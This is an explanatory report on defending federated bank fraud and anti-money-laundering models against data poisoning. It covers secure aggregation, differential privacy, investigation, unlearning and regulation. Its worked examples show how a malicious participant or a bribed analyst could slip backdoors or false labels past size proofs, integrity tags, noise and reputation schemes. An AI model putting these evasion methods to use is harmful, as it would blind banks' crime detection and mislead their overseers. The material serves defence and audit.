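A secure chip can run a program in a sealed compartment that the machine's owner can't read. The banks would encrypt their updates for the compartment, which would decrypt them, take their median and release only the result. This avoids most of the extra computation that cryptographic methods need, because the program works on unencrypted numbers. The banks would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a way to read the compartment from outside.

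The banks can also give up some privacy and let the server see totals for small groups. Suppose nine banks form three groups of three. Eight send +1 and a malicious one sends −20, so the group totals are 3, 3 and −18. The server can discard the third total, but it then loses the two honest updates in that group.

If the banks form new random groups every round, the server can find the culprit, because the culprit's group always stands out. An honest bank has a one in four chance of being in that group in any round. After three rounds, the expected number of honest banks that were in the culprit's group every time is 8 · (1/4)³, or about 0.13.

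The same calculation threatens the honest banks' privacy. If updates barely changed between rounds, four well-chosen groupings would give the server enough equations to work out all nine updates.

| Remedy | What it establishes | What can still get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of size | Every update is within a limit | Harmful updates inside the limit | 3–18 seconds of computing per participant |
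| Trial on others' records | The update works on known cases | Backdoors with unknown triggers | Independent computers to run the trial |
| Robust rule under encryption | The servers applied the rule correctly | Anything the rule would miss in the open | About 0.1 GB for ten participants |
| Published proof of exclusion | The operator followed its filter | Harmful updates that point the usual way | Minutes, and the operator reads every update |
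| Secure hardware | The agreed program ran | Anything the program would miss | Special chips, trust in their maker |
| Small groups | Which group's total is unusual | Attacks too small to shift a total | Weaker privacy, lost honest updates |

### DSFL's test on card fraud

In *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, Panth and Nigam (2026) describe DSFL, a form of secure aggregation for banks. They divided the public European card data among ten simulated banks on one machine, giving each bank a different mix of payment sizes. The shared model caught 91.2% of frauds, compared with an average of 68% for models trained at single banks.

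The test portion contains about 98 frauds, so these figures correspond to roughly 90 and 67 frauds caught. Each bank had only about 39 frauds to learn from on average, which probably explains most of the difference. DSFL's masks cancel exactly, so ordinary federated averaging should have produced nearly the same model. The result therefore supports sharing but provides little evidence about DSFL's security. Panth and Nigam also give no false-alarm rate, so the two recall figures are hard to compare.

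They also report that, in the test portion, the shared model caught $120,450 of fraud that the local models would have approved. That can't be right, because all 492 frauds in the full data set add up to only about €60,000.

DSFL defends against bad updates with an integrity tag. After the banks have committed to their masked updates, the server reveals a random challenge, and each bank multiplies its masked update by the challenge to get its tag. In the three-bank example, a challenge of 3 gives tags of 39, 15 and 1, because 3 · 67 = 201 wraps around to 1. The tags add up to 55. Multiplying the masked total by the challenge gives the same answer, because 3 · 85 = 255 wraps around to 55.

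If somebody changed A's 13 to 14 and left its tag alone, the two results would no longer match. But C's −20 passes, because C computed the correct tag for it. Panth and Nigam calculate that an update that doesn't match its tag has less than one chance in ten billion billion of escaping detection. They say that the tags do not detect a harmful update with a valid tag.

To catch those, they suggest applying robust rules to the decrypted total. These rules need several totals to compare, so the server would need a separate total for each group of banks. DSFL already divides banks into groups whose masks cancel internally, but the experiment had only two groups of five, so the server could not determine which total to trust if the two disagreed.

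A bank that drops out may also lose its privacy. The other banks reveal the masks they shared with it so that the server can correct the total. If the server had already received that bank's update, it could then remove the masks and read the update. The paper's privacy proof covers only the banks that stay.

DSFL's speed advantage matters little when few banks take part. Panth and Nigam estimate that a round with 1,000 banks takes 12.4 seconds, against 85.2 for Google's older design, but they measured only ten banks and extrapolated. They recommend groups of 20, so ten banks would all be in one group and save no time.

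### How differential privacy affects poisoning

Differential privacy can weaken an attack, partly because a system usually clips each update to a maximum length before adding noise. With a limit of 5, bank C's update of −20 becomes −5, so clipping limits the attack as much as requiring a proof of size would.

Differential privacy noise limits how much a few records can influence the model. One person's data can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, but for ten people's data the limit rises to e^(10ε). With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 for one person and 22,000 for ten. The guarantee is therefore nearly worthless against a laundering network with dozens of accounts, although it is useful against a single poisoned account.

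In many designs, each bank clips its own update and adds its own noise, so a malicious bank can also skip both steps. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* states that the model is private if every participant adds its noise correctly. A proof of the update's size can enforce the clipping, but it doesn't show that the bank added any noise.

Noise also hides attacks. Suppose nine honest banks would each send +1, a malicious one sends −5, and each honest bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. The −5 would stand out without the noise, but with it, at least one honest bank sends a value below −5 in about two rounds out of three. This is why Nayak's trimmed mean lost most of its benefit once the institutions added noise.

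Adding the noise after aggregation avoids that problem, but Krum can then need much more noise than averaging, because the amount depends on how far one bank can move the result. If ten banks clip their updates at 5, replacing one bank's update changes that update by at most 10 and the average by at most 1. According to *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026), the same replacement can move Krum's result by twice the clipping limit, which here is 10, because Krum may switch from one bank's update to another's. The group would then need ten times as much noise for the same privacy. The median can be just as sensitive.

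Adding noise to protect privacy makes rare crimes especially hard to detect. Suppose one bank of ten has found a new scheme and sends an update of 5 while the others send 0, so the average is 0.5. If all ten add noise with a standard deviation of 5, the noise in the average is 5/√10, or about 1.6, which is three times the signal. The bank would have to repeat its update for about ten rounds before the accumulated signal matched the accumulated noise, and each round weakens the privacy guarantee for its customers.

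More data makes the useful part of an update easier to distinguish from the noise. Mat Weldon of Britain's Office for National Statistics says in an interview in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Scalability Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) that the usual training method blurs updates so much that it needs very large amounts of data. Banks have many payment records but few confirmed cases of crime. According to NIST, the loss of accuracy from the noise is easier to manage for logistic regression and decision trees than for large neural networks.

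### More noise for banks with a low reputation

DPxFin, the system in which Kanagavelu and colleagues tested the inversion attack, varies the noise between banks. The server first averages all the updates and measures each bank's distance d from the average. The bank's reputation is

1 − d / (largest distance of any bank).

In the next round, the 30% of banks with the highest reputations add only a fifth of the standard noise, the next 20% add half, and the rest add the full amount. The server also weights each update by reputation.

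This formula always gives the most distant bank a reputation of zero, so its update has no effect in that round. That would remove the influence of a crude attacker, but also of an honest bank that had discovered something the others had not. If nine banks send 0 and one sends 5, the weighted average is 0 before noise is added. An attacker who stays close to the average gets a high reputation, more influence and less noise to disturb the attack.

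The low-reputation banks add the extra noise themselves, so a malicious one can leave it out. Customers of a typical bank also get less privacy than customers of an unusual one, and this difference is unrelated to how sensitive their data is. The server has to see each bank's update to measure its distance, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

DPxFin reduced the accuracy of the inversion attack from 92.9% to 58.5%. On the detection task, it was 89% to 91% accurate, one or two percentage points better than giving every bank the same noise. Training without noise was 92% to 94% accurate.

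These results don't show how well the system detects rare laundering. The researchers created about 2.4 million artificial laundering records to balance the data, then set aside a fifth of the combined data for testing. As a result, about a third of the test records were illicit, instead of one in a thousand, and many were close copies of training records. The researchers suggest that the reputation scores reduce the influence of malicious banks, but they did not test any poisoning attack.

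### Whether the UK-US prize challenge tested poisoning

The British and American governments ran a competition for privacy-preserving federated learning, with one track on financial crime. It ended in 2023 and had a combined prize pool of $1.6 million. A bank might take a winning design as proof of security, so it matters what the judges tested.

Innovate UK Business Connect's *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* describes the task. Swift supplied synthetic data on about a month of payments among 50 institutions, with anomalous payments labelled. A second data set contained banks' information about accounts, such as whether an account was frozen or under monitoring. The two sets had about four million rows. Teams had to train a model for Swift that used the banks' account flags without revealing them, with between one and ten simulated banks taking part.

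The judges awarded up to 35 of 100 points for privacy, 20 for accuracy, 20 for efficiency and scale, 10 each for innovation and usability, and 5 for adaptability. They measured accuracy by PR-AUC and compared each private model with one trained on pooled data. None of the categories covered resistance to poisoning.

Qi reports in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* that seven teams submitted complete financial-crime systems in the American competition and four reached the final. Scarlet Pets, from Rutgers University, came first. In Britain, the University of Cambridge and a team called STARLIT shared first place.

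Red teams then had two and a half weeks and full access to the code to try to break the systems. The winning red team, from ETH Zurich, concentrated on the account flags and found widely applicable attacks that exposed them with near-perfect accuracy, according to NIST's *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge*. The result is a reason for caution about privacy claims, even for systems that combine well-established techniques, as the finalists' did.

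The attacks the brief describes all aim to learn private information, such as whether a person's record was in the training data. None of them is poisoning, although the threat profile mentions malicious participants and hackers who break into a bank. The judges scored red teams mainly on how completely they broke a system's privacy claims and how realistic their attacks were.

NIST's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, which Britain's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit also published in November 2024, reports that the data contained no poisoned records and that the rules did not require systems to withstand participants who broke the protocol. Some systems resisted certain kinds of malicious behaviour anyway. The participants' data also followed the same distribution, which real banks' data does not.

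The winning designs might need different poisoning tests from those used on federated averaging. In the Scarlet Pets system, Swift trains the classifier on its own payments and encoded information from the banks, so there may be no set of model updates to compare. A malicious bank could report a frozen account as normal, and the encoding would help hide the false report.

The article's warning about data quality applies to all these systems. An organisation that can't look at the training data can't check its quality, or even whether it has the right format. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong, winners from the University of Liverpool, add that a malicious participant is hard to distinguish from an honest one with poor data, and that the server has no correct answer to compare them with.

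Each bank can still inspect its own records, so a group of banks could require every member to run the same label checks and report the results. This would find honest mistakes and some corrupt insiders, but a hacker who controlled a bank's systems could falsify its report. The commitments used in zero-knowledge proofs could help investigators. A bank that keeps its updates and the secret values that open its commitments can later prove exactly what it sent.

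Testing whether a complete system withstands poisoning takes more work. In the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), Weldon says it is easier to design a new federated system than to red-team one, because each has many parts to test separately. Huang and Dong add that researchers lack a common way to describe poisoning attackers, which makes defences hard to compare. A group of banks could start by running the test that the prize challenge left out, with all the privacy protections switched on. One simulated bank would send a backdoor within the permitted limits, another would send an update reflecting a genuine discovery, and the group would measure how much of each reached the shared model.

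## Investigating suspected poisoning and satisfying supervisors

Tests before launch can't rule out poisoning, so a bank also has to notice when a model in use starts to miss crime it used to catch. It then has to find the cause, repair the model and tell those who need to know. Finding the cause comes first because retraining may overwrite the labels that would have shown what went wrong.

### Signals that a model has changed

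A bank can also use the trusted dataset with which it checks purchased records to test every new version of the model, as long as it never trains the model on that dataset. Because the cases stay the same, a fall in recall must come from the model or from the calculation of its features. The test can't measure how well the model detects schemes that are newer than the dataset.

Planted test cases are invented frauds or laundering schemes that a tester feeds into the system to see whether they raise alerts. If the model catches all 30 versions of a planted scheme, its true miss rate for such cases is probably below 10%. Planted cases also test the staff, since a bribed analyst may dismiss the alerts they raise. The tester has to remove these cases before the next training run and before anyone files a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a fictitious customer.

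A bank can also keep the previous model running in the background alongside the new one. Suppose each flags 10,000 of the same million payments, so the number of alerts looks normal, but the new model does not flag 1,500 payments that the old one did. If many of those 1,500 go to the same country, investigators can start with payments to that country. This comparison needs no confirmed labels, so the bank can use it from the new model's first day.

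Cases confirmed later, through complaints or police requests, are the best evidence of what the model missed, but many complaints arrive late, so measured recall is too high for recent months. If a model catches 800 of 1,000 frauds, and 60% of the other 200 victims complain within a month, measured recall is 87% after that month and 80% once everyone has complained. The bank should compare months at the same age, such as January's payments at the end of March with February's at the end of April.

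### What 200 known cases can reveal

Suppose a model catches 160 of 200 known illicit cases, a recall of 80%. If the cases are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.8 · 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055,

or about 5.5 percentage points. Now suppose poisoning opens a hole that lets ten of the 160 through. Recall falls to 75%, which is within the margin, so a bank that watches only the overall figure could put the change down to chance. Comparing two months with separate samples of 200 is less sensitive still, because the margin for the difference is about 8 points. Getting the margin for one sample down to a single point would take about 6,150 confirmed cases.

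The bank can learn much more from the same 200 cases by checking which results changed. Suppose the old and new models disagree on only ten cases, and the new model misses all ten. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 times. Retraining usually changes more results than that, in both directions. If the new model misses 18 cases that the old one caught but catches eight that the old one missed, recall falls by the same ten cases, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

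Sorting the cases by scheme helps most. Suppose 12 of the 200 follow one pattern, and the new model misses all 12. If its true recall were 80%, the chance of this would be 0.2¹², or about one in 240 million. Small groups are less informative because a model with 80% recall misses both cases in a group of two 4% of the time. A bank with 50 such groups should therefore expect two false alarms at every check.

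### Attack, drift or a broken data feed

Models also get worse because of drift, the engineers' term for changes in how customers and criminals behave. A bank can tell drift from poisoning by testing the old and new models on the old reference cases and recent confirmed ones.

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Both models catch the old cases but miss the recent ones | Drift, or criminals who have learned to evade the model |
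| The old model catches the recent cases, the new one misses them | Something in the latest training run: poisoned records, honest labelling errors or a code change |
| The new model misses one type of old case | False labels concentrated on that type, or too few recent examples of it |
| Both models get worse on the same day | A broken data feed or feature calculation |

Timing helps too, because banks generally leave a model unchanged between training runs. Misses that begin the day a new version goes live suggest a problem with the training, while a start two weeks later suggests another cause, unless an attacker waited before using a backdoor.

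None of these tests can distinguish a bribed analyst from a careless one. To tell them apart, investigators need to know whether the false labels trace back to one person, one purchased batch or a group of linked accounts, and who profited from them. Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that any meaningful response depends on independently verifiable evidence of who acted, what changed and when. A bank that didn't already record this may never learn whether it was attacked. It can still repair the model, since the first repairs are the same whether the false labels were deliberate or accidental.

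### Freezing the evidence

As soon as the bank suspects poisoning, it should suspend automatic deletion and copy the training set with the labels as they stood at the time, along with the case notes, access logs, feature code, model versions and suppliers' files. AML law already requires banks to keep many of the original records for years, but not the old labels.

General security advice can conflict with this. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has guidelines on AI systems that list data poisoning as a threat and call for monitoring and incident management. They also call for proper disposal of training data and models at the end of their life, according to Alston & Bird's *Singapore cybersecurity agency publishes guidelines on securing AI systems*. A fraud model and its training data should arguably be kept for as long as any later model learns from the fraud model's decisions.

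Signed hashes reveal tampering with the copies. A hash is a short code computed from the whole file, and changing a single label changes the code. At each training run, the bank can sign the hash and the date and deposit them with someone outside the data team, such as another bank. If an insider later edits the file, its hash won't match the deposited one.

A single code for the whole file will no longer match once the bank has to delete a customer's record. The bank can instead compute a code for each record, then a final code from all of these. If it later deletes a record but keeps that record's code, it can still prove that the other records are unchanged.

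In AML, the bank also needs to mix a secret random number into each record before computing its code. Otherwise, somebody who knew an account's payments could compute the code once with the label "reported" and once with "not reported", and see which one matches.

*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping such codes on a shared ledger, run by the operator and one or two participants, and storing the encrypted files elsewhere. Ten banks that know one another could probably manage with a signed list and several copies. Either way, the codes prove only that the records haven't changed since the bank signed them, not that the labels were true. They also can't restore an erased file.

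### Returning to an earlier model

A bank that has kept every version of its model can search for the one in which the weakness first appeared. If the weakness persists in later versions, the bank can test the middle version and halve the range each time, so 12 monthly versions take at most four tests. It can then put the last unaffected version back into use.

That version may be months old and have been trained without examples of newer schemes. The bank could run it alongside the current one and raise an alert when either flags a payment. If each flags 1% of payments, the two together flag between 1% and 2%, which may be more than the investigators can handle for long. The bank also has to correct the customer histories because missed thefts change the features that any version of the model uses, as in the Milan experiments.

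Next, the bank rescores the payments made since the gap in detection appeared. For AML, this can raise suspicions about months-old transfers, which the bank must then assess and perhaps report.

### Finding the records or the bank responsible

Investigators can start from the missed cases and look for the training records that caused the model to accept them. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence scores to find these records, then removes the effect of the suspected poison. Investigators can also use a cruder method, retraining the model several times, each time without one analyst's decisions, one purchased batch or one month of data, and checking which omission lets the model catch the missed cases.

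A shared model is harder to investigate because the evidence is spread across the banks. The operator is also a possible suspect because, as Mohammed and colleagues point out, it could collude with a participant. If each bank keeps a fingerprint of every model it receives, the banks can check in minutes whether they all received the same models.

Local checks let the group use evidence that its members cannot share. Each bank runs the same test on its own confirmed cases and reports only the number of cases and how many each version of the model caught. Combining results from ten banks with 200 cases each would reduce the margin of error from 5.5 percentage points to about 1.8. If one bank falsely claimed that the model caught all 200 of its cases, the overall detection rate would rise only from 80% to 82%, though the bank could distort the figure for a pattern that few other banks have seen.

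Suppose the hole appears in version 14 but not in version 13. The updates sent in that round are then suspect, but secure aggregation has hidden them. An independent reviewer inside each bank, who may lawfully see its AML decisions, can retrain from the frozen copy of the data and check whether the result matches the update the bank committed to sending. The reviewer tells the group only "match" or "no match". A mismatch suggests that someone altered the update or the data after training. Even if the results match, the bank's labels could have been false from the start. The check works only if the bank has also kept its software version and random settings, since training with different random numbers gives a different update.

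### Retraining when some of the poison is still there

Retraining without the bad records, which computer scientists often treat as the ideal remedy, can fail after poisoning. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that investigators rarely find every poisoned record, and the new model learns the same behavior from the ones they miss.

The bribed analyst described earlier dismissed 20 of the 25 alerts that showed one network's pattern. If investigators find 12 of those 20 and delete them, the next model trains on 13 examples of the pattern, of which eight (62%) have false labels. If they correct the 12 instead, it trains on 25 examples, of which eight (32%) have false labels. Correction is therefore better where the bank can establish the right label.

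Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Schoepf and Foster designed a method for cases where investigators have identified only some of the poisoned data. Unlearning with this method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

Results elsewhere are uneven, even when the defender knows exactly which records are bad. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on a standard set of small photographs with either flipped labels or backdoors. How well the methods removed the damage depended heavily on the type and setting of the attack. One method kept the model accurate when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000.

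### Removing one bank's influence from a shared model

Expelling a bank stops its future updates but doesn't remove the effect of its earlier ones on the model. Federated unlearning is meant to remove that effect. Simply subtracting the bank's old updates gives the wrong result, because the other banks computed their later updates from a model that those updates had already changed.

Suppose the right value for one weight is 8, and it starts at 0. In each round, each honest bank sends an update equal to three-quarters of the remaining distance. Nine honest banks each send 6 and one malicious bank sends −54, so the average is zero and the weight doesn't move. The same happens in the second round. The operator then discovers the attack, deletes both malicious updates and averages the rest.

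| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the malicious bank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After deleting its updates | +6 | +6 | 12 |
| Trained without it from the start | +6 | +1.5 | 7.5 |

The honest banks sent 6 again in the second round only because the attack had undone their first update. Deleting the attack afterwards counts that correction twice and overshoots.

Practical methods therefore estimate how the other participants would have behaved. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) stores selected past updates and uses them to rebuild the model. In tests on images, handwriting and medical data, this was up to two or three times faster than retraining. For a group of banks, that saving may not justify an approximate result. Their fraud models are tiny compared with language models, so retraining is often practical, provided that the remaining banks still have the data they used.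 Methods that need each bank's past updates also conflict with secure aggregation.

Verifying the removal is harder than performing it. Nguyen and colleagues list five goals. The removal should be complete, so that no influence remains, and correct, meaning that the operator followed the agreed procedure. It should also be prompt, leave the remaining participants' contributions intact and be reversible. Reversibility would matter if an investigation cleared the expelled bank. These goals conflict because, for example, stronger proofs take longer and a thorough removal is harder to undo.

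Cryptography is best at proving that a procedure was carried out correctly. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proves that a server has only a negligible chance of passing off a forged result. But a server can correctly carry out an unlearning procedure that removes too little. Secure hardware can show that the right program was loaded, but not that it ran to the end undisturbed, and a ledger shows only what the operator recorded.

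Other certificates address completeness. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes some that show a named participant has been removed and the model is close to one retrained without that participant. Closeness is weak assurance against a backdoor, which affects so few payments that two models can agree on almost all of them even if only one contains it. Randomness in training makes the comparison even less reliable, as *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) points out. For poisoned data, that paper measures success by how much the poison's effect has fallen.

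Banks should probably adopt that last test. If the investigation began with 12 cases the model missed, the group can check whether the repaired model catches them, then try new variations on the same pattern. An operator could fake the results it reports, so each bank should run the test on its own copy of the model.

### Warning partners without revealing a suspicion

Other users of a poisoned model need a quick warning, but a detailed one could reveal a SAR. Suppose a bank tells its partners that the model misses import firms in a certain town that send money to a certain country. If only two firms fit that description, the partners can guess whom the bank suspects.

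The bank can release the information in stages. It first asks everyone to stop using version 14 and return to version 13, without giving a reason. Before the bank describes the pattern, someone with access to the AML files counts how many customers fit it and broadens the description if there are too few. The bank shares names only through the legal routes for sharing between banks. The group should agree in advance that any member may suspend a version for a few days, so that a suspension becomes routine and reveals little. The time limit also stops a malicious member from keeping a good model out of use.

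| Step | How secrecy gets in the way | Workable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a change | Few confirmed laundering cases, and banks can't pool them | Each bank tests its own cases and reports totals |
| Separate attack from drift | Only in-house staff may compare AML decisions | An in-house reviewer independent of the developers |
| Freeze evidence | Old labels overwritten, records erased on schedule | Dated copies with a signed code for each record |
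| Return to an earlier model | The supplier or operator holds the old versions | Every bank keeps each version it receives |
| Find the source | Evidence at another bank, masked updates | Each bank's reviewer recomputes its own update |
| Retrain | Other banks have deleted the data they used | An agreed retention period, with a legal basis for it |
| Notify others | A description of the pattern may identify a suspect | Suspend the version first, describe the pattern later |

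### Which rules name poisoning

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit about poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". The article also covers evasion and model poisoning, a term it uses for tampering with pre-trained components rather than with updates in shared training.

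But Article 15 doesn't apply to most of the models discussed here. Annex III of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, with an express exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The exception doesn't mention money laundering, but AML models seem to fall outside the list anyway, because it has no entry for a bank's transaction monitoring. The high-risk rules could still apply if a bank also used its fraud or AML scores to decide who gets a loan.

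Even for high-risk systems, the duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk obligations, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The rules for Annex III uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

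The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks since January 2025 and covers their information technology, including the systems that run fraud and AML models. It requires banks to detect, record and manage incidents, and to report major ones to their supervisor. Under the technical standards, a bank must submit its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

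DORA doesn't mention poisoning, and the most likely kind may not count as an incident. DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of network and information systems. A hacker who changes labels clearly does that, but a launderer who makes ordinary transfers from real accounts and waits for the bank to train on them does not obviously do so. A bank could argue either way, so it would be sensible to ask its supervisor before it has a case to classify.

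Article 45 of DORA also lets financial firms warn each other about cyber threats by sharing information, such as attackers' techniques and signs of a break-in, within trusted groups that protect confidential and personal data. A description of a backdoor's trigger would fit that provision well, but the provision doesn't override the ban on tipping off.

American regulators replaced their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on AML models. The Federal Reserve's new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers machine-learning models but not generative AI, agentic AI or simple fixed rules. It is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

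The text never mentions poisoning or attackers. It recommends monitoring for changes in products, clients, data relevance and market conditions, all of which can change for innocent reasons. Much of its other advice would still help an investigation, including comparing predictions with real outcomes, documenting models and having independent experts challenge them. It applies the same principles to suppliers' models, but acknowledges that a supplier may withhold its code and data.

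Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for not following the American guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI. This could be an opportunity to raise data poisoning.

In Singapore, MAS issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026 that apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that firms should meet two of the sections from October 2027 and two more by October 2028. Oversight and risk management systems come first, and controls over each model's life cycle follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Xinhua's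 *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four key expectations: clear accountability, managing risk throughout the life cycle, managing third-party AI, and doing all this in proportion to the risk.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Bank fraud and AML models | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to Annex III uses from December 2027 | Fraud detection excepted, AML monitoring not listed | Named |
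| DORA | In force | Covered as part of the bank's technology | Not named |
| US model-risk guidance | In force, not enforceable | Covered, except generative and agentic AI | Not named |
| MAS guidelines | Issued, effective from October 2027 | Covered | Not among the four key expectations |

### Who answers for a poisoned shared model

A bank still has a duty to detect and report laundering when another member's corrupted update causes it to miss some. Under DORA, a bank that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations. MAS takes the same position on AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

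Individuals can be liable too. The New York City Bar Association cites a former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank, whom FinCEN fined $450,000 in 2020 over violations of AML law. That case didn't involve poisoning. A compliance officer deceived by an attacker would have a better defence than one who had neglected the system, especially if records showed that the bank tested each version of the model before using it and acted on the warnings.

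The bank may be able to recover its losses from whoever caused them, but only if the contract provides for it and the evidence survives. Before joining, it should settle who may suspend a model, who pays for retraining and who investigates the operator. The last question is easy to overlook, because in many designs the operator would otherwise run the investigation.
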